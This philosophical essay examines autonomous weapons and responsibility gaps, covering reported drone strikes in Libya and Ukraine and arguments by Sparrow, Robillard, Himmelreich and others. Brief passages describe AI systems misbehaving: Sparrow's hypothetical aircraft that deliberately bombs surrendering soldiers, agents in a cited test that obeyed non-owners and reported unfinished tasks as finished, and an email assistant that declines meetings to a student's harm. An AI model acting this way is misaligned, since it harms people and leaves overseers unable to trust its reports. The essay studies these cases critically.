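# Autonomous weapons and moral responsibility on the battlefield

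## What autonomous weapons are and what it means to be responsible for a death in war

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian guardian of the laws of war, defines it in nearly the same words, as does the United States military in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. (Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* gives both definitions.) In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed land, sea and air vehicles that would carry out attack missions on their own, and critics ridiculed the plan as fantasy. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) describes it as a reality, at least for targets that are easy to identify, such as missiles, planes, ships and tanks.

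Much of the moral debate about autonomous weapons concerns responsibility. If a soldier shoots a civilian, others can ask him why, and blame him if his answer is bad. If software picks the target, the engineer, the commander and the operator can each say, perhaps truthfully, that they never chose that person's death. Some philosophers conclude that nobody could then be fairly blamed, and call this a responsibility gap. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "autonomous" and "responsible" mean, and people in the debate often switch between several meanings of each.

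### Selecting and attacking

"Selects" here means little more than finding a match. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains that the weapon's sensors pick up heat, movement, shape or speed, and its software compares the readings with a stored target profile. If they match, the weapon strikes. The ICRC points out that the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The definition does not require a weapon to fly without a pilot, or even to use artificial intelligence.

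Three other kinds of military technology resemble autonomous weapons but don't meet the definition. A remotely piloted drone has nobody on board, but a person watches its video feed and decides when to fire. A homing missile steers itself, but towards a particular tank or aircraft that a person has already picked. Many drones in Ukraine now finish their attacks this way, locked on to a target an operator has designated. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets, and a person then approves or rejects them. The magazine +972 and the *Guardian* described two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, as decision-support systems of this kind. The Israeli military disputes the description and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. A decision-support system does not become an autonomous weapon when the person approves targets hastily, but if the approval is hasty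 enough, the difference hardly seems to matter.

Military writers often sort weapons by where the human stands relative to the "loop" of finding and attacking a target:

- In the loop, a person approves each attack. The crew of an American Reaper drone, who release each missile themselves, are in the loop.
- On the loop, a person supervises and can stop the weapon. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, can find, track and fire on an incoming missile by itself while a sailor watches, ready to halt it.
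- Out of the loop, a person does neither. An attack drone that picks its own target and has no radio link to its operator is the plainest example.

Phalanx in its automatic mode therefore counts as an autonomous weapon even though a sailor supervises it, because he can veto an attack but does not have to approve it. His ability to use that veto depends on how many seconds he has. Outlook India notes that these labels are not agreed legal categories, and that how much control humans actually have depends on the weapon's design, how a military deploys it, and whether anyone can intervene before it strikes.

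### Two meanings of autonomy

Roboticists use "autonomy" to mean operating without supervision. Autonomy in this sense is relative and comes in degrees. As Müller puts it, a system is more or less autonomous with respect to human control. Moral philosophers usually mean something stronger, which is choosing one's own ends, or at least being able to examine and reject ends received from others. Müller notes that only the stronger kind grounds responsibility and personhood, so a machine can have a lot of technical autonomy without raising any question of its own responsibility.

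A weapon can easily have the first kind without the second. On 6 July 2026 Russian operators reportedly sent a drone towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and software on board, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, picked the aim point. Nobody supervised the final approach. But it was people who wanted propane tanks destroyed, and the drone had no means of weighing whether they were worth destroying. The city's air-defence commander, Colonel Serhii Minaiev, said of such attacks: "Machines are making decisions to strike." That's true if "decision" means picking one object out of several. It doesn't follow that the machine had purposes of its own. (The reverse case exists too. A conscript under his sergeant's eye has almost no freedom from supervision, and he can still refuse to shoot a prisoner.)

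Learning systems can find and exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. One might argue that this blurs the line, but he is describing unforeseen ways "to achieve their goals", and finding a surprising way to reach a fixed goal does not give a system a new one. The difficulty of prediction is still a real worry, because it affects whether the humans knew what they were launching, which matters more for their responsibility than for the machine's.

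### Kinds of responsibility

Something is causally responsible for a death if it helped cause it. A drone, its battery and the officer who launched it can all be causally responsible for the same death. Moral responsibility belongs only to moral agents, beings that can respond to moral reasons and whom others can fairly praise or blame. Legal responsibility is what a legal system imposes on a person, a company or a state, such as criminal guilt or a duty to pay compensation.

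Criminal guilt, moral blame and a state's duty to compensate don't always go together. A state might owe compensation for a strike in which no individual did anything wrong. A soldier who enjoys killing, but is careful to do it only when the rules permit, commits no crime but still deserves moral criticism. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably is unlikely to face prosecution, because international criminal law requires human intent tied to a specific attack. He may well be right about criminal guilt, but the commander could still be morally to blame, and the commander's state could still owe compensation.

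"Responsible" can also refer to duties people have before anything goes wrong or to blame afterwards. Müller gives the example of a car, where the maker is responsible for its technical safety, the driver for driving, the mechanic for maintenance and the public authorities for the roads. After a crash, people ask who failed. The same is true in war, where anyone planning an attack must do everything feasible beforehand to verify that the target is a military one. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reads this duty strictly, and writes that the choices of many AI weapons cannot be fully predicted or explained in advance, as the law requires. But the rule he links to, Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires feasible precautions, and no artillery officer could meet a standard of full prediction. His narrower point is stronger, that if nobody sees the particular target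 before the weapon strikes it, it's unclear who has verified it.

A death can follow even when a person has done their whole duty. Müller remarks that we do not assume that someone is responsible for every event. A responsibility gap requires a *wrongful* harm, so a death for which no one is responsible is not necessarily a gap. War has its own rules about which killings are wrong.

### Distinction and proportionality

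These rules belong to *jus in bello*, the moral and legal rules on how a war may be fought, as distinct from whether it should be fought. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objects. A truck is a lawful target when it carries shells to the front, but not when it carries flour to a village bakery. Soldiers also stop being lawful targets when they are wounded or surrendering. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told the American broadcaster NPR that autonomous weapons may fail to recognize when soldiers are no longer lawful targets, because they cannot read contextual signals as a human does (WGCU, *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*).

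Proportionality is the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. A commander may bomb a missile launcher knowing that the blast will probably kill a shepherd nearby, but he may not flatten a full apartment block to kill one sniper on its roof.

Proportionality depends on what the attacker expected, and distinction depends on what he aimed at. Neither depends only on who died, so a lawful attack can kill civilians, and an attack that happens to kill nobody can still be criminal.

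### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually give two conditions for blaming someone for a wrong. Both go back to Aristotle, who thought that force and ignorance excuse. The control condition is that the person's act or omission made a difference to the outcome, and that he could have acted otherwise. The knowledge condition is that he knew what he was doing and what was likely to come of it, or would have known had he taken reasonable care. The last clause is needed because ignorance doesn't excuse people who are to blame for it.

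Take a gunner who fires a howitzer at an ammunition dump. The shell lands 300 metres away, on a farmhouse, and kills the farmer.

If the propellant charge had a flaw that no reasonable inspection would have caught, the gunner is causally responsible but not to blame. He controlled the firing, but he neither knew nor could have known that this shell would fall short. If instead he used yesterday's wind readings because he couldn't be bothered to get today's, he also didn't know where the shell would land, but he is to blame because his ignorance was his own doing. If a forward observer gave him false coordinates and he had no reason to doubt them, the observer is to blame instead. And if he knew that shells from this gun often scatter by 300 metres, and knew that a family lived in the farmhouse, he took a risk with their lives. Aiming at the dump doesn't excuse him, and his only defence is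 that hitting it was worth the risk, which is a claim about proportionality.

The gunner doesn't steer the shell in any of these versions, since nobody steers a shell once it has left the barrel. So the control condition can't require him to control the shell all the way to the target. Control over whether to fire is enough, provided he knows, or should know, roughly what firing will do.

An officer who launches an autonomous weapon resembles a gunner, but he may know less about how his weapon can go wrong. AP (2026) reported that the ICRC, in a statement during the November 2026 arms talks in Geneva, called autonomous weapons "unpredictable", unlike a bullet, whose path is distinct and predictable. A gunner has tables of how widely his shells scatter, and the misses cluster around the aim point. A target recogniser can pick the wrong kind of thing anywhere in the area it searches, and the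 officer may have no table of how often that happens. If more testing could supply the table, the officer's position is a harder version of the gunner's. If it couldn't, he may fail the knowledge condition through no fault of his own, although he would still have to justify launching a weapon he understood so poorly.

### What is known of actual use

The first widely reported case came from Libya. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo there reported that, during the fighting of 2020, piloted combat drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel added that operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data connection. The report established that Kargu-2s had reached Libya,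 in breach of the embargo, but not that one had picked its own target or killed anybody, and the "or" leaves open which weapons hunted down the forces. News outlets nonetheless soon ran headlines announcing the first killing by an autonomous drone. The manufacturer's chief executive later denied that the drone could attack unless an operator pushed a button.

On 10 June 2026, *New Scientist* reported a more specific claim, about a Ukrainian test from about two years before. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a drone company and supplied the technology, said that ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres towards the front over about ten minutes and then entered a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. The drones sent back no video. Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026) reproduces a passage from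 the report in which he said, "Everything it sees will be killed." If that description is accurate, the weapon did nothing to apply the rule of distinction, and compliance depended entirely on whether the people who chose the area were right that only Russian soldiers were in it.

The evidence for the deaths is thin. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, which relays the *New Scientist* article, reports that piloted drones sent afterwards found a couple of soldiers and a truck among the targets. No recording shows the attack, and Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones for a living, did not oversee the test. Castellanos-Jankiewicz nonetheless treats the deaths as fact. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) writes "if confirmed", which seems the better wording. Ukrainian rules bar AI from making the final decision to strike, and Channel 24's *Автономний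 український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* quotes an officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment as saying that his unit flies nothing that selects and hits targets without an operator.

The Zaporizhzhia strike has the best documentation. Kramer (2026), writing for the *New York Times*, reported that the drone hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two others. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, lists the grounds for thinking that no human was guiding it:

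- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.
- Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, without encryption. They could read the terrain images loaded for navigation, and the code, they said, showed which kinds of object counted as targets.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. This evidence is also limited, because it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is a party to the war, and the wreckage reporters photographed came from two other drones.

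The case is also a weaker example of machine choice than it looks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths, given that the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim". But the drone killed those people because it failed to clear a building on its way in, not because it mistook them for propane tanks. Morally, that resembles the gunner's stray shell, and it raises the same questions: was the petrol station a military target, and what did the operators expect to happen if a drone came down among the flats around it?

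Accounts from late 2026 disagree about how much such weapons are used. AP cited activists who said that drones able to strike independently had been used in select instances but not widely deployed. This is compatible with Vesti.bg's *ООН настоява за ограничения на автономните оръжия* (2026), which reports that the monitoring group Autonomous Weapons Watch had found no fully autonomous system in routine operation as of August. But NPR reported that humans still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, and Slovenske novice's *Ubijalski roboti človeka ne potrebujejo, generalni sekretar ZN pozval k ukrepom* cites experts who see no evidence of fully autonomous weapons in any armed conflict. NPR's statement is probably correct for the great majority of strikes, but if applied to all of them it conflicts with the forensic evidence from Zaporizhzhia. The Slovenian report's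 flat denial is even harder to defend.

Some of the disagreement is about words, because governments did not agree on even the basic elements of a definition until September 2026. Anyone who counts Phalanx as an autonomous weapon will say such weapons have existed for decades. The rest of the disagreement arises because the facts are hard to check. Hindustan Times observes that a drone that finds its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one whose operator chose the target. The two differ in their software and in what a person did before the strike. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the software because it was unencrypted.

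## The argument that no one would be responsible

When an ordinary machine kills someone, people hold its maker or its operator responsible. If a crane drops its load, the manufacturer may have used bad steel, or the driver may have been drunk. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn undermine this way of assigning blame. Such a machine can change its rules while it runs, so its maker and its operator cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that they lack the control that would make it fair to blame them. Society could refuse to use such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

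Matthias was writing about learning machines in general. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, made a similar argument about weapons, and in their case he did recommend refusal. The argument in *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) comes down to these steps:

1. A war is just only if there is someone whom others can fairly hold responsible for the deaths in it, above all the deaths of civilians.
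2. Once a weapon is autonomous enough, it is unfair to hold its programmers responsible for what it does.
3. It is also unfair to hold the officer who ordered its use responsible.
4. Nobody can hold the machine itself responsible.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. So it is wrong to send such weapons to war.

Sparrow's main reason for requiring that someone be responsible is respect for the people killed. He writes that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them without anyone taking responsibility for the decision. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. Responsibility also matters in practice, because courts can't try war crimes without culprits, and wars would presumably get worse if the trials stopped. Sparrow allows for accidents, which happen in every war, but he condemns any weapon whose nature makes it "typically impossible"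 to hold individuals responsible for the deaths it causes.

In his view, programmers escape blame for two reasons. First, if they told the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the buyer accepted that risk. Second, a weapon that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

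Sparrow concedes that if the weapon is merely hard to predict, the officer is responsible when it hits the wrong target, just as a gunner is responsible for shells that land off target. But he finds it odd to say this about weapons that their makers advertise as smart. When a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does but don't determine it. The less they determine, the greater the risk that the officer is blamed for a decision he did not control, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame him at all. Sparrow also holds that punishment must make the wrongdoer suffer, and he doubts that a machine could ever suffer.

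Requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, though Sparrow expects military pressure to remove that person eventually. He adds that approval may not be enough. A fighter pilot who fires at an icon because software has marked it as hostile is relying on the software's classification as well as his own judgement.

### The aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers

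Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The AI does this deliberately, not because of a targeting error or confused orders. A human pilot who did the same would immediately face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an AI does it.

Sparrow suggests that the aircraft might have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or might have wanted to frighten other enemy soldiers, test its weapons, or avenge robots that the enemy had destroyed. Which reason it had matters a lot for who is responsible, although it doesn't matter for Sparrow's purposes as long as none of them justifies the act.

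If the aircraft bombed the surrendering soldiers because it calculated that holding prisoners would take too many resources, then its designers let it weigh military burdens without absolutely prohibiting attacks on people who have surrendered. Every military lawyer knows that rule, so leaving it out is plainly negligent, and Sparrow himself agrees that negligent programmers are to blame. If the aircraft instead wanted revenge, it could mourn its comrades and resent their killers. It is then no longer obvious that the aircraft can't be responsible for what it does, and a court might reasonably begin its inquiry with the aircraft itself.

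Sparrow's argument works only if the designers forbade the act and tested the aircraft properly, and the aircraft did it anyway for reasons of its own, while being too simple to be held responsible. One can imagine such a machine, but Sparrow's story doesn't establish that anyone could build one.

### Child soldiers and landmines

Child soldiers are Sparrow's best evidence that such in-between agents exist. A child soldier makes decisions, and his commander does not fully control him, but he is too young to understand the moral weight of what he does. When an army of children kills civilians, Sparrow writes, nobody is responsible for the deaths. He stresses that the problem does not depend on children being unreliable. Sending a child assassin might be a surer way of killing a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height, but the child might still kill someone else because he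 can act for himself.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that children can leave such a gap. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed a British toddler, James Bulger. If their parents could not reasonably have foreseen the killing, no one was fully responsible for it. Nobody had armed those boys or sent them out. But Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight, so he and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Simpson and Müller don't think this is only because Kony's aims were evil, since even in a good cause it is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who is only nearly competent to use it, as when a driving instructor hands a learner the keys and stays at home.

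This seems right, and it seriously weakens Sparrow's comparison. He treats the child's half-formed judgement as reducing the adult's responsibility, but in the case of the learner driver, the learner's half-formed judgement is the reason the instructor is guilty.

Sparrow's comparison with anti-personnel mines has a similar weakness. Critics usually object that mines harm soldiers and civilians alike. Sparrow adds that when an army uses them "no one is taking responsibility" for who lives and who dies. That's true, but people can be responsible without taking responsibility. If a sergeant lays mines on the path to a village school and a girl steps on one, it is no defence that he didn't pick her. People condemn him for exposing anyone who came along to that risk. Mines are a good precedent for banning a weapon, as most states did in the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, but they give little support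 to the claim that a weapon leaves nobody to blame.

Sparrow ends with a dilemma. It is unfair to the dead if no one takes the blame when the aircraft kills, but it is unfair to the officer if he takes it, because he may have had no control over what the aircraft did. Blaming him is clearly unfair if he could not have known better, for example because his superiors ordered him to launch a weapon whose test results they had kept from him. But then the superiors are to blame. The dilemma holds only if it is unfair to blame anyone in the chain of command, however senior.

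### Must there be someone to blame?

Simpson and Müller's main argument is about a different kind of gap, which they introduce with the example of a bridge. An engineer has to build the bridge to a required degree of reliability, which they call its tolerance level. For example, it may have to last a certain number of years, withstand a certain range of temperatures and carry vehicles of up to five tons. If someone drives a seven-ton truck across and the bridge falls, the driver is to blame. If it falls because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if people die when the bridge falls in a once-in-300-years flood, and guarding against such floods would have been a waste of money, nobody is to blame for the deaths.

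A single bad outcome doesn't show whether a drug is good enough. Suppose a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in a thousand. Checking whether it meets that standard requires data from many patients. The manufacturer knows the drug will harm some people and may owe them compensation, but if the drug meets the standard and does enough good, the manufacturer does no wrong by selling it.

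Weapons would work the same way. Regulators would set the required reliability, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions it was built for. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part, the weapon might still attack, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants, and no one would be to blame for that. Simpson and Müller call this a blameworthiness gap and argue that leaving it open can be permissible.

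Using autonomous weapons is permissible only if the risk is fair to the people who bear it, and enemy civilians never agreed to bear it. To work out when the risk would be fair, Simpson and Müller adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a small risk of death and a government can reduce that risk in different ways.

| What the government does | Expected deaths |
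|---|---|
| Nothing: everyone faces a risk of 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Cuts everyone's risk to 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Cuts the risk of 19 million people to 1 in 19 million, but raises the risk of the other million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| Removes the risk for 10 million people and cuts it to 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |

The policy with eleven deaths saves more lives than an equal cut, but it makes a million people less safe for the sake of the others, and Simpson and Müller agree that this is objectionable. The policy with ten deaths is also unequal, but it makes nobody less safe. They argue that reliable autonomous weapons would resemble this second policy. Soldiers on the side that has the weapons would face no risk, and civilians on the other side would face less than they face from human soldiers. So they require that the risk to enemy civilians be lower than with an all-human force,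 and as low as the technology allows. They consider it a hard question whether real weapons can achieve this, but they expect that some will, most obviously in air combat, under water and in nearly uninhabited places.

There is a difficulty here that one of their own examples brings out. They imagine weapons that patrol parts of Syria and attack pickup trucks with heavy machine guns mounted on the back. A farmer who carries an irrigation pump on his pickup might look very similar. Say that a district has 1,000 civilians, and that human soldiers would have killed each of them with a probability of 1 in 100, or ten people in all. The machines cut this to 1 in 1,000 for 900 of them but raise it to 1 in 20 for the 100 who drive about with pumps. The expected number of deaths falls from ten to about six, and the farmers are five times likelier to die than before. That is the policy Simpson and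 Müller reject. By their own principle, then, the weapons would have to be safer for each recognisable group of civilians, which is a much harder test than being safer on average. (Software that recognises objects tends to make the same mistake about everyone who looks a certain way.)

Their approach also gives a slightly uncomfortable answer about Sparrow's aircraft. Suppose tests show that it massacres prisoners once in 10,000 missions and that human pilots do so once in 1,000. If the same two conditions apply to prisoners, their approach favours the aircraft, even though there may be no one to blame for a massacre it commits, as there would be with a human pilot. Sparrow could call this a real loss, and perhaps it is, but soldiers thinking of surrendering would presumably rather face the aircraft, and it's hard to see whose preference should count for more.

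Some philosophers doubt that a responsibility gap would matter even if there were one. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, takes this view and asks pessimists to explain what the problem is. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that the view makes no sense, because calling something a gap in responsibility already implies that something is missing that ought to be there. Champagne may well be right about the word "gap", but Königs could drop it and still say that nobody is to blame for some deaths and that this is not always terrible.

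In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) says a responsibility gap exists when something that can act but can't be responsible does a thing, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done it would have been. He notes that animals fit this definition. A wolf that kills a shepherd leaves a gap, and the family grieves, but they don't conclude that anything has gone wrong with morality. If an autonomous aircraft is worse than the wolf because somebody sent it, then the person who sent it is the obvious one to hold responsible.

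### The programmers

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), Michael Robillard denies that the machine breaks any chain of responsibility. He says in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that a weapon either is a moral agent or isn't. If it isn't, its behaviour comes from earlier decisions by people, each of whom is responsible to the extent that they meet the usual conditions of knowledge and control. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. If the weapon is a moral agent, it is responsible itself, and we may be wronging it by making it fight our wars.

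He compares the software to an institution, and thinks it makes no moral difference whether a computer or an office full of workers carries out a decision procedure. This is persuasive for a weapon with hand-written rules. If a hundred clerks had applied a bad targeting rule, everyone would blame the people who wrote it, and those people are still to blame if a computer applies it.

The comparison fits a learning system less well, because nobody wrote the rule. An engineer who trains software to recognise tanks never specifies what a tank looks like. But she and her colleagues choose the training pictures, decide what the software is rewarded for, run the tests and decide how many errors to accept. If all the pictures come from a desert and the army then uses the weapon in a town, someone can be blamed for that mismatch.

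Robillard doesn't deal well with machines that are only partly autonomous. He says that such a machine would be responsible in proportion to its autonomy, which suggests that the humans keep the rest of the responsibility. But nothing guarantees that the shares add up to the whole. A ten-year-old is autonomous enough to do things his parents don't expect, and it isn't clear that he bears whatever blame they escape.

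Robillard also worries that the idea of a gap gives people who build weapons less reason to ask whether they were at fault, because it lets them think of a machine's acts as cut off from their own decisions. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, has the same worry about commanders. He thinks the most pressing danger is that such systems become "a pretext for surrendering their own responsibility for judgment", and that the temptation grows as competition with China makes any hesitation look like weakness. People in the chain of command therefore have a motive to find Sparrow's argument more convincing than it is, though the argument could be a convenient excuse and still be correct.

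### The officer

Sparrow excuses the officer on the general principle that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does. This principle looks false. A gangster who hires a killer is responsible for the murder, even though the killer is a free adult who could have refused. The gangster wanted the victim dead, but people can also be responsible for harm they did not want. If a shopkeeper sends a man he knows to be violent to collect a debt, and the man puts the debtor in hospital, the shopkeeper is to blame even though he did not want the debtor hurt.

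In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman makes the point with a case from the Iraq war. Steven Green, an American private, slipped away from his post with other soldiers, and together they raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer Qassim Hamzah al-Janabi. Green also shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. He had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill people, and at one mental health screening he had mentioned four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis. The army kept him on duty. His superiors were at fault for that, but their fault doesn't make Green less guilty. Schieman concludes that soldiers and their commanders always share responsibility in war, and that a commander's competence matters morally as well as his intentions. An officer who launches a weapon that he has reason to think can't recognise a surrender is in much the same position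 as Green's superiors.

But Green himself also bore blame, and if a machine takes his place, that blame would either pass to the humans or disappear. Schieman says it passes to them, because the weapon is a tool. Himmelreich is more willing to grant that an autonomous weapon acts and decides in a minimal sense, which makes it more like the officer's subordinate than a tool. He also agrees with Sparrow that responsibility requires control, but he tries to show that the officer has enough of it.

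Himmelreich's definition of control is strict. An officer controls whether something happens if he can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if he gave the order and would not happen if he didn't. So an officer who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound controls whether the bombs fall on it. An officer who orders a weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets does not control whether it attacks a particular truck, because it might easily have picked another truck, or nothing. He does control whether the people in that region face the weapon at all, because without his order nobody would have been at risk from it. Himmelreich describes this outcome as "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed". Those words alone would be true whatever the officer did, but he adds in a note that the weapon has been deployed.

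To show that responsibility for a risk can be enough, Himmelreich imagines a killer with two victims at his mercy, who starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but it would be absurd to excuse him for that reason. Because the killer wanted a death and the officer may not have, Himmelreich adds a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers after an injured climber, knowing the danger, and loses both the climber and a ranger. The commander wanted everyone to survive and may have done nothing wrong, but still owes people an explanation. In the same way, the officer who launched Sparrow's aircraft has to answer for the risk that it would bomb surrendering soldiers, whether it did so by mistake or on purpose.

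Himmelreich's reply is the most careful of these, but it is limited. Someone can have to answer for a mistake without being to blame for it, and Himmelreich leaves open when the officer would be to blame. He is also too quick to conclude that the officer could have foreseen the mistake because everyone knows that mistakes happen. Every driver knows that he might kill someone, and we don't blame him on that ground alone. An officer with no idea how often his weapon misidentifies people has foreseen little more than the driver has.

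Under other theories of responsibility, the officer is to blame for more. On a tracing theory, a drunk driver who has lost control of his car is still responsible for hitting someone, because the crash traces back to his decision to drink. By the same reasoning, the officer could be responsible for the bombing itself and not only for the risk of it. Sparrow's argument works only if this theory is false, and he gives no argument against it.

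### Accepting the blame in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) accept nearly all of Sparrow's argument, including that neither the programmers nor the machine can be responsible, but they argue that someone else could be. A president or a general could issue what they call a blank check, agreeing beforehand, as a condition of holding her office, to take the blame and the punishment for whatever the machines did, even if nothing but that agreement connected her with it. Champagne and Tonkens admit that this resembles scapegoating, but the scapegoat has consented, and they point out that a ship's captain already accepts blame for what her officers do. If nobody were willing to agree, the weapons would not be deployed.

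There is a lot to be said for having a general accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions as a way of making leaders careful, but it is less convincing as an account of moral responsibility. If a mother volunteered to serve her son's sentence for murder and the court agreed, somebody would be in prison, but the murderer would still have gone unpunished. The general also could not tell the families of the surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example why the soldiers died, which is one of the things Sparrow said the families were owed.

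Champagne and Tonkens reply that responsibility doesn't always need a causal link to the act, and that the agreement can supply the connection. But a general who signs and then sends out machines that she knows may break the laws of war has taken a serious risk with other people's lives, and she would be to blame for that even if she hadn't signed. If she only signs, and other people decide to send the machines, her signature doesn't make her guilty of anything they did. Either way, the agreement adds publicity and an incentive, which may be worth having.

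Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) call this kind of acceptance a moral gambit. The term fits because whoever signs is betting that the machine will work as intended. She risks her career and perhaps her freedom, while the people near the target risk their lives and had no say in the decision.

### Between a tool and an agent

Sparrow's argument therefore applies only to a machine autonomous enough that its acts can no longer be attributed to the people who made and deployed it, but not so autonomous that it is responsible for them itself. He acknowledges this, describing a range between tools and full moral agents, with unclear boundaries at both ends. He predicts that weapons will enter this range as they become more autonomous, but that going beyond it will be difficult. He considered the weapons of 2007 well below this range.

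Robillard thinks no machine could fit Sparrow's description, which is of something that makes its own choices but can't be held responsible for them. The ten-year-olds who killed James Bulger suggest that such things are possible, since they chose to kill but were arguably too young to be fully responsible. Simpson and Müller have the better answer, that such machines could exist but a person who arms one and sends it into battle is responsible for doing so. If that's right, the closer a machine comes to fitting Sparrow's description, the more obviously reckless it is to give it bombs, and the easier it is to find someone to blame.

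It is also doubtful that Sparrow's argument applies to any present weapon. He describes a machine with internal states that work like desires, beliefs and values, which can revise its beliefs and whose orders don't determine what it does. Champagne and Tonkens take him to mean one that can reject its programmed rules, and in 2013 they judged every existing military robot irrelevant to his argument. Simpson and Müller guess that a system qualifies once it can choose its own goals. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had a fixed list of target types, so it falls far short of this. Matthias's argument was about machines that change their own rules as they operate, and a drone doesn't do even that if engineers freeze its software after training. Such a drone may still be very hard to predict, but Sparrow puts weapons that are merely hard to predict in the same class as artillery.

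AI agents, which plan, break a goal into smaller ones and carry out long series of actions with little supervision, are a more serious candidate. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) cites a live test in which researchers found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners and agents that reported unfinished tasks as finished. A weapon controlled by such an agent and ordered to reach a bridge by noon might treat a column of prisoners as an obstacle. That weapon would be much closer to Sparrow's aircraft than anything that existed when he wrote. But an officer who arms such an agent after these failures have been published has been warned about them, which weakens the excuse that he couldn't have foreseen them.

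### From blame to acceptable risk

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, would drop the idea of a responsibility gap. They argue that when an autonomous machine does harm, either the harm is blameless or the blame is indirect and belongs to designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. (In war, the list should also include at least the officer who decides when and where to use the machine.) They focus on whether people have built the machine so that its level of risk is morally acceptable. If they haven't, there is a control gap. In the surrender case, the important question is then whether anyone had shown before take-off that the aircraft would hold its fire when soldiers gave up.

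A practical worry remains, which is that someone may be to blame but nobody can find out who. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Whether or not one accepts the new terms, failing to find out who is to blame is a different problem from there being nobody to blame, and it is more likely with a weapon that dozens of teams have worked on.

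Baum and colleagues offer the strongest recent reply to Sparrow, though their main example is an assistant that manages email. They argue that anyone who puts an AI agent to work takes on a role with a duty to guard against the harm the agent might do. She meets that duty by specifying in advance what the agent is for, what it may not do and when it must hand a matter back to her, and then by inspecting what it did and revising her instructions. If harm follows anyway, she must explain and justify those arrangements, even if she was not at fault and did not control the particular act. They call this strict moral answerability. Suppose a professor's email assistant declines so many meetings that a student loses his supervision. The professor didn't decline the meetings herself, but she must explain why her instructions didn't protect her students.

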